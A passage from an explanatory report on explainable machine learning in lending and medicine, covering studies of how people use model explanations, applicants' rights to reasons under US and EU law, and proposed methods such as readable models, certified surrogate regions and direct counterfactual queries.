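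Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it. A wrong score from the model was by far the strongest predictor of a wrong decision (odds ratio 0.19), but that would also happen if the cases the model scored wrongly were hard for people too. The reported effects don't show whether reviewers followed wrong scores more often when they came with an explanation. Greater confidence could also be harmless if reviewers had been underconfident before.

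The study also tested whether the usual quality scores predict what reviewers think of an explanation. The zero baseline scored best on the deletion test, and the version based on past cases with chosen outputs scored best on the insertion test and on sparsity, which measures how far the attributions concentrate on a few features. Reviewers found both versions confusing. In a case-by-case analysis, none of the standard scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. This last result is hard to interpret because the screen always showed four bars, so a sparser explanation was no shorter to read.

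Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and about two-thirds of the group were already familiar with Shapley values. For each dataset, few said they knew the subject, so most of the evidence comes from technically skilled people doing an unfamiliar job.

Earlier experiments relied more on professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Belém and colleagues gave fraud analysts real transactions in three stages. The analysts first saw only the data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models. They were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Seeing the score made them less accurate, and adding explanations recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

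In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) reran the earlier experiment under conditions closer to real fraud work and found no evidence that the explanations helped. They concluded that seemingly minor choices in the design of such a study can reverse its result. The earlier result may therefore not be a good reason for a lender or payment company that has already decided to show scores to add explanations.

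### Clinicians

The best-known positive result comes from surgery. In *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (2018), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues asked anaesthesiologists to judge from recorded operations whether a patient's blood oxygen was about to fall dangerously low. The doctors did much better when a system showed them the predicted risk and each feature's attribution. The researchers estimated that doctors who anticipate 15% of these events unaided could anticipate 30% with the system. Because the system showed the risk and the attributions together, the risk figure alone may have produced the whole improvement.

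Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written case histories and chest X-rays. The explanations were pixel attributions, shown as heat maps of the X-ray.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% unaided |
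|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

Most of the difference came from the prediction. Results were slightly better with heat maps for both models, but the improvement for the biased model was not statistically significant. Most of the harm from the biased model remained, even though a clinician who studied its heat maps could have noticed that they highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, the kind of error that explanations are supposed to expose.

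Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence without improving their decisions. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive care clinicians use treatment recommendations for sepsis. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the system, but many followed only parts of a recommendation and rejected or delayed the rest. Recording only whether a clinician agreed with the system would not capture this partial use.

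### What a refused applicant might want

An applicant who is refused a loan may want to know why, how to get one next time (which researchers call recourse), or whether she can have this refusal reversed (contestability).

Marginal Shapley values give the applicant in the credit example a reasonable explanation of why she was denied the loan. They are less helpful for recourse because they rank the missed payment first, and she can't undo it. It would be more useful for her to learn that clearing her debt would get her the loan.

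Even that advice may be incomplete. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that such statements usually treat features as independent, although changing one often changes others. If she had to empty her savings to clear the debt, and the lender's model also used savings, the lender might still refuse her. Someone has to work out how changing one part of her finances would affect the rest of her file.

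One short explanation will seldom serve both recourse and contestability. An applicant looking for recourse treats the lender's refusal as correct and wants to know what she could change, such as her debt or income. An applicant contesting the refusal suspects that the lender should change its decision. If she suspects discrimination, she wants to know about the role of sex, race or age, which are no use as advice.

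### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an explanation is weak ground for overturning a loan refusal. They assume that the applicant has a correct rule of thumb about lending. If she knows that a higher income never lowers the chance of repayment, other things being equal, and LIME gives her income a negative coefficient, she seems to have found a mistake in the model.

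One theorem gives a condition under which a LIME surrogate shows that the model's estimate falls as income rises for some cases similar to an applicant's. Suppose the surrogate lowers the estimated chance of repayment by 2 percentage points for each extra €1,000 of income, and incomes in the altered copies of her data have a standard deviation of €3,000. Income then moves the surrogate's estimate by a typical 6 points. If LIME varies the features independently and the surrogate's typical error is below 6 points, the model's estimate must fall as income rises somewhere in the neighbourhood, because a falling line would fit a model that never did this no better than a flat line would. The model is then wrong somewhere nearby, but it could still be exactly right about her.

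The argument is even simpler for counterfactuals. Suppose an applicant is refused a loan and learns that someone almost identical to her would have got it. If two such similar people ought to get the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it may be the other person's. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result for anchors, which are sets of feature values that nearly always produce the same decision for cases close to the applicant's. But they conclude that a Shapley variant based on counterfactuals can't reliably reveal even a nearby error, because it relies heavily on the model's outputs far from the applicant.

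The best reply is that an applicant needs less evidence than this to start a challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to make the lender review it. A serious possibility of error is enough for a review, and a nearby error that conflicts with sound lending practice might qualify. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such errors can be a starting point, but regard them as a very weak signal because most models have some.

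The reply is stronger when the objection isn't about accuracy. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he were white, he has grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision, even if the model predicts performance well. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical grounds, so their argument doesn't count against this use of explanations.

An attribution is a weaker tool than a counterfactual for checking whether a decision was discriminatory. A nonzero exact marginal Shapley value for race proves that the model uses race, which should be enough for a review, but not that race changed this applicant's result. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores race, because positive and negative effects can cancel. Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a woman whom it would have accepted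 as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. Checking every combination of k yes/no characteristics takes 2^k − 1 counterfactuals, or 31 for five characteristics.

Some cases require evidence that an explanation of the model cannot provide. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned away from low-skill service jobs after personality tests. A counterfactual explanation could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have to show that his illness explained the result and that it had little bearing on the work, which he could support with reports from previous jobs.

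### Evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards. One is evidence that the data on file are wrong. If the missed payment in the credit example is a clerical error, correcting it should get the applicant the loan. An attribution can help her look for the error by showing which entries matter, especially if the accompanying reason includes the recorded value. But showing her the whole file is more reliable, because the explanation may leave out the incorrect entry.

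Equally good models can also disagree about the same applicant. For example, one training run might produce the lender's formula and another the stand-in that uses credit history. For a new applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a long credit history, the formula gives 0.8 and the stand-in gives 0.2, so her loan depends on which model the lender happened to train. A faithful attribution for the formula would not reveal this.

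Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when models from different training runs disagree about a case, the chance of a wrong decision is at least the share of models in the minority. If 70 of 100 models would refuse an applicant and 30 would accept her, at least 30% of the models are wrong about her. This doesn't show that a particular refusal is wrong, because if refusal is correct, the 30 models that would accept her are the ones in error. Agreement doesn't prove a decision correct either, since all 100 models could make the same mistake. Model disagreement therefore seems better suited to triggering a review than to overturning a refusal.

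The third kind is information that the model never used, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues support its use with a theorem that basing decisions on more features never makes them wrong more often, provided the probabilities are correct. This holds when the lender's threshold is one half, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%, and 100 applicants with the same file have a risk of 15%. The lender accepts them all and is wrong about 15. New information then shows that half of them have a risk of 30% and the other half have no risk. The lender now refuses the riskier 50 and is wrong about the 35 of them who would have repaid. It may still prefer this, because a default costs more than a lost customer. New information should improve decisions by the lender's standards, but it won't always reduce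 the number of people wrongly refused.

Both papers also argue that applicants should be able to query the model with changed inputs. An applicant could then test her own suspicions instead of relying on whichever counterfactual the lender chose to send. This matters because lenders and applicants often have opposed interests, and whoever controls a model can make its attributions look harmless.

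Query access has drawbacks. Eight queries would reveal the lender's whole formula in the credit example, and queries to larger models can expose trade secrets or other people's data, so lenders would have to limit the number of queries. Applicants may also not know what to ask. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* therefore suggests that case workers who know the law, the model and earlier disputes help them. Case workers would cost far more than an automatic bar chart, but they could also help with evidence from outside the model.

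### What US law requires

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary says the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

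Regulation B requires lenders to give the main reasons for denying credit, and attributions come close to providing them. Its commentary accepts one method that picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For a generalized additive model, marginal Shapley values give the same ranking. If features interact, the lender must decide how to split their joint effect, and the regulation doesn't say how.

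The choice of value function could make an adverse action letter false. In the credit example, conditional Shapley values would list the short credit history as a reason, although the lender never scored it. An attribution could therefore satisfy Regulation B only if it is true to the model and the lender can show that it is.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, has taken a similar view in two circulars. In the 2022 circular, it rejected the excuse that a lender's technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). It added in a footnote that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In the 2023 circular, it warned lenders against picking a reason from the regulation's sample form if it doesn't accurately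 describe their actual reason. Banking Exchange notes that accurate, understandable reasons are especially hard to give when a model uses data with no obvious link to creditworthiness. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* advises lenders to document how they turn model outputs into reasons, so that fair-lending reviewers can check the reasoning.

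According to RiskTemplate (2026), a website about compliance documents, the CFPB had not withdrawn its 2023 circular as of April 2026. Withdrawing it would remove the CFPB's interpretation of Regulation B, but the regulation would still require lenders to give applicants specific reasons.

The newest federal document adds little for applicants. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of AI. The title of the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is the US government's new name for AI in general. The framework sets no new expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and examiners are to fit their reviews to how much is at stake.

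The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when assessing a system's risk. It also reports the OCC's warning that complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain but don't change the bank's legal duties. An examiner could therefore ask how a bank validates its SHAP values, but the framework doesn't specify what would count as good enough.

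The campaign group Better Markets objects that the OCC's AI guidance for banks ignores the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already guarantees reasons, so the audits would add more than the guaranteed explanation. An applicant who receives two plausible reasons cannot check whether the model used them.

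The same month, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies for unfair practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A faithful attribution might identify rent history as the main reason for a refusal, but it can't show whether rent history is a proxy for race. An auditor needs to compare results across groups to check that.

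### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions, to state their view and to have a human intervene. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include some credit scores. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that these rights already cover much of the evidence they recommend, including query access and a measure of disagreement between models, though the regulation mentions neither.

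The Court went into more detail in case C-203/22 of February 2025, which concerned an Austrian customer refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent changes in her personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

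An attribution meets only part of this standard. If it is faithful, it can show a person which of her data counted, but not how different data would have changed the result. In the credit example, the Shapley value for high debt is less than half the amount by which clearing the debt would lower the score. A short list of what-if results would follow the Court's suggestion much more closely.

Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, a consumer can ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess her creditworthiness. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A bar chart of feature attributions could form part of the explanation, but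 it doesn't describe the risks of the processing, and it can't replace a person who has the authority to reconsider the decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. A person seriously harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An attribution might identify some of those elements, but it doesn't show the system's role, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the score or simply accepted it. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it may add little to the Consumer Credit Directive for ordinary loans.

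The AI Act's duties for these high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so lawyers could dispute whether a refused applicant can already rely on it.

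## Changes proposed for high-stakes use

Researchers have proposed changes that range from replacing the complex model altogether to publishing how a lender calculated its attributions.

### Use a readable model

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models, such as short rule lists or small scoring formulas, instead of explaining complex ones. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that matched a complex model everywhere could replace it, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. The second claim is too strong, because an explanation can leave things out without being false.

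The lender in the credit example could replace its formula with the best additive fit, 0.4A + 0.3B, without changing any decision. Removing either problem would then lower the score by exactly that problem's coefficient. But every score would differ from the original by 0.1, which would matter if the lender also used scores to set interest rates.

Vidal and Ferry stress that many models often predict almost equally well, so a lender can choose a readable one among them. Comparisons on tabular data mostly support this, provided the readable model can include some interactions. Enouen and Liu's additive models kept up with neural networks on bike demand and tree species only when they included interactions. In credit scoring, boosted trees modestly outperform logistic regression. A drop of one percentage point in accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions per 100,000 applications.

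Finding the best readable model used to be hard because p features have 2^p possible subsets. Vidal and Ferry report that by 2016 exact methods could find the best sparse linear regression for problems with hundreds to a few thousand features, and that a recent method for graphics processors handles up to 100,000. A lender choosing the best 5 of 20 features has only 15,504 combinations to try.

Readable models are much less competitive on photographs, such as Enouen and Liu's birds, and on free text. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that Rudin's advice no longer covers many uses of language models, because a decision tree can't replace a language model. Leonelli proposes limiting what the language model does. In a benefits office, it would read the documents and propose values for variables such as income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with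 explicit probabilities that experts specify in advance, would then determine eligibility. If the proposed values contradicted each other, the network would make the language model reread the documents.

An applicant could dispute a particular value or link in such a system. But the design is untried, and Leonelli describes translating text into variables as an unsolved problem. The language model could still misread a payslip for reasons nobody can reconstruct, although the applicant would at least see the wrong income.

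### Limit how complicated the model can be

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are informative for decision trees only when the recipient knows a maximum depth for the tree, so they suggest including a fact about the model's complexity with each explanation. Under this proposal, a lender has to disclose the depth limit as well as keep the tree within it.

A limit on how fast the score can change also helps with counterfactuals. Suppose a lender points a refused customer to a similar case that scores 0.3 and would get the loan. Without a limit, the customer knows the decision only for that case. If the lender also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 2 when the features change by one unit, everyone less than 0.1 away from that case must score below 0.5 and get the loan. Günther and colleagues prove that such counterfactuals are informative if the lender also reports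 the score.

The limit on how fast the slope can change has to be tight. In the earlier example, the slope never changed by more than 1 per unit of x, so a customer with a SHAP value of 0.5 at x = 0.5 could be sure that her score was rising with x. If the limit were 2, the slope could be anywhere from −0.17 to 2.17, and she could no longer tell whether her score was rising or falling.

Boosted trees can't meet a limit on slopes because their outputs jump. But limiting the depth of each tree is easy, and the benefit is more practical than the theorem's. A tree of depth 2 tests at most two features on any path, so a sum of such trees has no interactions among three or more features. Single-feature effects and pairwise interactions then account for every score exactly.

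The evidence for this proposal is almost all mathematical. Günther and colleagues mention that image networks trained to resist small disturbances often have gradients that people can interpret, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. They leave open how to present a complexity limit to recipients of explanations. Few loan applicants could use a limit such as "maximum depth 6", so it would mainly help auditors.

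### Certify the region where a surrogate holds

A surrogate can fit the model well on average but poorly near the applicant. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, a surrogate agreed with the model much less near the explained case than across the whole neighbourhood, because most sampled cases were farther away, where the fit was better.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst error instead of the average. Its program searches for the largest box around a case in which the surrogate's output stays within a stated distance of the model's. It samples points in a trial box and compares the two outputs at each. The program then tries a larger box if every point passes, or a smaller one if any point fails.

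Random sampling can miss a bad spot. Suppose the surrogate breaks the limit by some margin in part of the box, and F is the share of the box where the error is within that margin of its worst value. With Q uniformly drawn points, the probability of wrongly certifying the box is at most

exp(−Q × F)

If the bad spot fills a fraction F = 0.001 of the box, about 3,000 sampled points bring the chance of missing it below 5%. But F shrinks quickly as features are added. With 20 features, a bad spot half as wide as the box in every direction fills less than a millionth of it, and bringing the chance below 5% takes about 3.1 million points. Nobody knows F in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled errors, which may not include any from the bad spot.

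The test used an artificial function whose correct box was known. The surrogate's slope was off by 0.25 for every feature, and the permitted error was also 0.25. The errors add up across features, so with d features the box's correct half-width is 1/d. The table gives average results for uniform sampling.

| Features | Correct half-width | Found with 10 points per box | Found with 10,000 points per box |
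|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

The program tried ten boxes per explanation, so the results in the last column took up to 100,000 model runs per explanation. Even then, another sampling strategy gave 0.117 for ten features, which made the box 17% too wide.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also explained boosted trees trained on home-equity credit applications with 23 features. LIME's regions were typically wider than SHAP's, but for one applicant LIME's surrogate exceeded the permitted error even at the applicant's own values. They also reused certified explanations for other applicants, which saved about 80% of LIME's model runs. However, they counted an applicant as covered if the top 60% of the applicant's features were inside the region, while the guarantee applies only if all of them are. In a separate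 check, the error usually stayed within the limit for these applicants.

A certified error of 0.25 is too large for many decisions. In the credit model, the surrogate 0.4A + 0.3B gives the refused applicant a score of 0.3 without the missed payment and 0.4 without the high debt. If the lender certified the surrogate's actual maximum error of 0.1, the applicant would know that the model's scores would be at most 0.4 and 0.5. The first change would then get her the loan, and the second would fail only if her score was exactly 0.5. If the lender certified an error of 0.25, the scores could be as high as 0.55 and 0.65, and she couldn't be sure that either change would work.

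*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes certifying the conditions in which explanations are reliable. It uses conformal methods, which set error bounds from a model's performance on held-out cases, to find where faithfulness stays above a minimum and instability stays below a maximum. In some conditions, predictions meet the standard for certification but explanations do not. The reliability of an explanation certificate is limited by the quality of the test used to measure faithfulness.

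An outsider would find it much harder to check a lender's explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers auditors who can collect only decisions and the explanations that came with them. With many features, these auditors may need an exorbitant number of queries to detect made-up explanations. The lender, or a regulator with access to the model, would therefore have to certify the explanations.

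### Report uncertainty and ties

A bar chart that shows a missed payment at 0.25 and high debt at 0.20 ranks the missed payment first, even if the estimates are too rough to support that order. *φ-Table* adds two checks to SHAP rankings of features across many cases: how well a linear surrogate reproduces the model, and how much the surrogate's coefficients vary when the analyst refits it to resampled data.

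The same idea applies to a single refusal. Suppose the lender estimates Shapley values from random feature orders, and in each order the missed payment's contribution is either 0.15 larger than high debt's or 0.05 smaller. The average difference is 0.05 in favor of the missed payment. With ten orders, its standard error is 0.032, and high debt ranks first about 5% of the time. The lender should report a tie or draw more orders.

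The lender has to calculate the standard error of the difference directly. The two attributions always add up to 0.45, so when one is too high, the other is too low by the same amount. Treating their errors as independent would give a standard error of 0.022 instead of 0.032 and make the lead look more certain than it is.

Using more orders doesn't remove the error from a small background sample. Suppose the lender fills in absent features from 100 randomly chosen past applicants and uses every order. The lead of 0.05 then has a standard error of 0.039, and about one sample in ten would rank high debt first. The lender would need about 235 background applicants for the lead to be significant at the usual 5% level. Using the whole file would remove this error.

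Reporting ties is easy and suits refusal letters, because a letter can name both reasons without ranking them. But an error bar covers only the variation that the analyst resampled. The lender's formula doesn't use credit history, yet credit history has a conditional value of 0.117, and enough data would give that value a very narrow error bar. Someone who wanted to know what the formula uses would then be confident that it includes credit history.

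### Compare with an approved applicant

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues, all then at the bank Wells Fargo, compare a refused applicant's score with that of someone the bank would approve, rather than with the average of all past applicants, many of whom were also refused. They use baseline Shapley values to divide the difference, preferably measured in log-odds, among the features. The features that contribute most to the difference can then serve as the reasons in the refusal letter.

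If the model is a sum of functions of two features each, the bank can divide the difference for each pair separately. Twenty features form 190 pairs, each with four combinations of values, so the calculation takes 760 evaluations of these functions instead of about a million runs of the full model. Nair and colleagues rule out LIME for comparing two applicants who are far apart, because a single local surrogate may not fit the model at both.

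They also recommend considering models in which risk can only move in the expected direction as a feature changes. In such a model, no feature can count in the refused applicant's favour if she is worse on it than the approved applicant.

The bank still has to choose the approved applicant. Nair and colleagues say that banks commonly use someone with the best or nearly the best value of every feature, and suggest that typical values might be more reasonable. The nearest point at which the bank would approve the loan is another option, and so is the nearest one reachable through features the applicant can change. In the credit model, this choice decides the letter:

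| Approved applicant used for comparison | Missed payment | High debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem (score 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.30 | missed payment |
| High debt only (score 0.2) | 0.60 | 0 | missed payment |
| Missed payment only (score 0.3) | 0 | 0.50 | high debt |
| Average of the three | 0.33 | 0.27 | missed payment |

The official commentary on Regulation B also accepts comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The approved applicant closest to the threshold is the one with a missed payment, so a lender that compared the denied applicant only with her would give high debt as its only reason.

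*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, by Agus Sudjianto of the Wells Fargo team and Denis Burakov, reports the same effect in simulated credit records. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. The delinquency was the main reason for the refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad group who had narrowly passed. With the same model, the main reason changed to card use when the applicant was compared with those who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their credit on average.

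A lender could choose whichever comparison gives the most convenient reason for its decision. It should therefore fix the rule for choosing the comparison before it sees the application, and an auditor should check how often another reasonable rule would change the main reason.

The method also mixes values from two people, which can produce records no one could have. Sudjianto and Burakov deal with one case by treating card balance, credit limit and utilisation as a single block, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit.

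Sudjianto and Burakov instead measure how much a feature adds to the evidence about default once the rest of the record is known. If the rest of a record implies a 10% risk and card use raises it to 20%, the odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, and the added evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81. In the credit model, a missed payment would add no evidence, because the short history already reveals it. Sudjianto and Burakov rightly say that their measure does not give reasons for a refusal.

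### Ask the model the question directly

If the refused applicant wants to know what would have got her the loan, the lender can change her record and run the model again. The model outputs 0.2 without the missed payment and 0.3 without the high debt, so either change alone reverses the refusal. The Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.20 wrongly suggest that neither change would be enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach after proving that attributions guarantee little about such questions. It needs few model runs when the features are yes/no and only a few change together. A lender whose model has 20 such features can test every change to one, two or three of them in 1,350 runs, fewer than the 5,000 that LIME's software uses by default for one explanation.

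Continuous features are harder to test because there are infinitely many values to try. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a score that can't change faster than a feature does, and ask whether the score ever rises by at least 0.01 when some features each increase by up to 0.05. The tester tries random combinations of increases and reports an effect if the score rises at all. Their formula implies that the number of runs needed for a 90% chance of finding a real effect grows exponentially with the number of features.

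| Features changed together | Runs needed, by their formula | Runs needed if the effect is in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 |
| 5 | 224 | about 7,200 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22 million |

The formula holds if the combinations that raise the score lie well inside the range tested. The last column allows for a case that Bilodeau and colleagues overlook in their proof, in which the score rises only when every feature is close to its maximum increase. Random combinations then raise the score much less often. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that uses no other information about the model.

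A lender with access to the model's internals can do better. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) divides the possible inputs into regions and certifies those in which every input gets the desired decision. If the nearest certified region is 0.3 away from an applicant and the nearest region not yet resolved is 0.2 away, the smallest change that would reverse her decision is between 0.2 and 0.3. The lender can stop the computation early and still give her a valid change, with a limit on how much larger it is than necessary.

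Günther and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual constrains a deep tree's other predictions, because every case closer to the original must get the original decision, while an arbitrary counterfactual doesn't constrain them. Most programs search with heuristics and don't guarantee that they have found the nearest counterfactual.

The changed record may also be unrealistic. *CONFEX* (2025) shows that the search for a counterfactual can end up in an area with no real data, even when the model is required to be confident about the result. It therefore bases its measure of confidence on real cases near the proposed one. This makes the model's answer more trustworthy, but someone still has to check whether the applicant could make the change.

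An auditor checking whether the lender's formula uses credit history should not restrict the search in this way, because the test requires a record that no real applicant has.

### Publish how the attributions were made

The applicant's missed payment has an attribution of 0.117, 0.25, 0.33, 0.375 or 0.40, depending on the value function, the comparison group and whether the lender explains the score or the decision. Each value is correct for its settings, so an attribution reported without them means little.

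In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They trace most differences between methods to five choices: the value function, the reference, the path between the reference and the case, how altered copies are generated, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. SHAP users mainly have to state the value function and the reference, and LIME users how they generate altered copies. A lender should also state whether it explains a probability, log-odds or the final decision, and how large the estimation error is.

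Disclosing the background data takes almost no effort, but it raises a privacy problem because the data are other people's financial records. The lender might therefore publish a summary and give the full data only to auditors. An auditor with the model and the data could then recompute any attribution.

Publishing poorly chosen settings doesn't improve them, and most applicants would gain nothing from learning that their lender uses a marginal value function. Sarpong and Commey wrote their checklist for researchers, and no one has tested whether it would improve lenders' explanations.

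### Matching the change to the question

| Question | Most suitable change | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which features does the model use? | A readable model, or direct tests that include unrealistic records | Tests of a large model can miss a rare combination |
| Why was this applicant refused when others were approved? | Comparison with approved applicants chosen by a fixed, published rule | Another reasonable rule may give another main reason |
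| What would have changed the decision? | Direct queries, with a limit on how much smaller a change could be | The applicant may be unable to make the change |
| How far does this surrogate apply? | A certified region with a small permitted error | Sampling can miss a bad spot |
| Is the order of the reasons reliable? | Error bars, ties and published settings | The figures may be precise answers to another question |
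| Was the decision wrong? | None of these | The answer depends on evidence from outside the model |

A lender can start with direct queries and published settings, because neither requires a new model. For the refused applicant, the lender needs only two queries to write a letter citing her missed payment and high debt and explaining that she would have got the loan if she had had only one of these problems.
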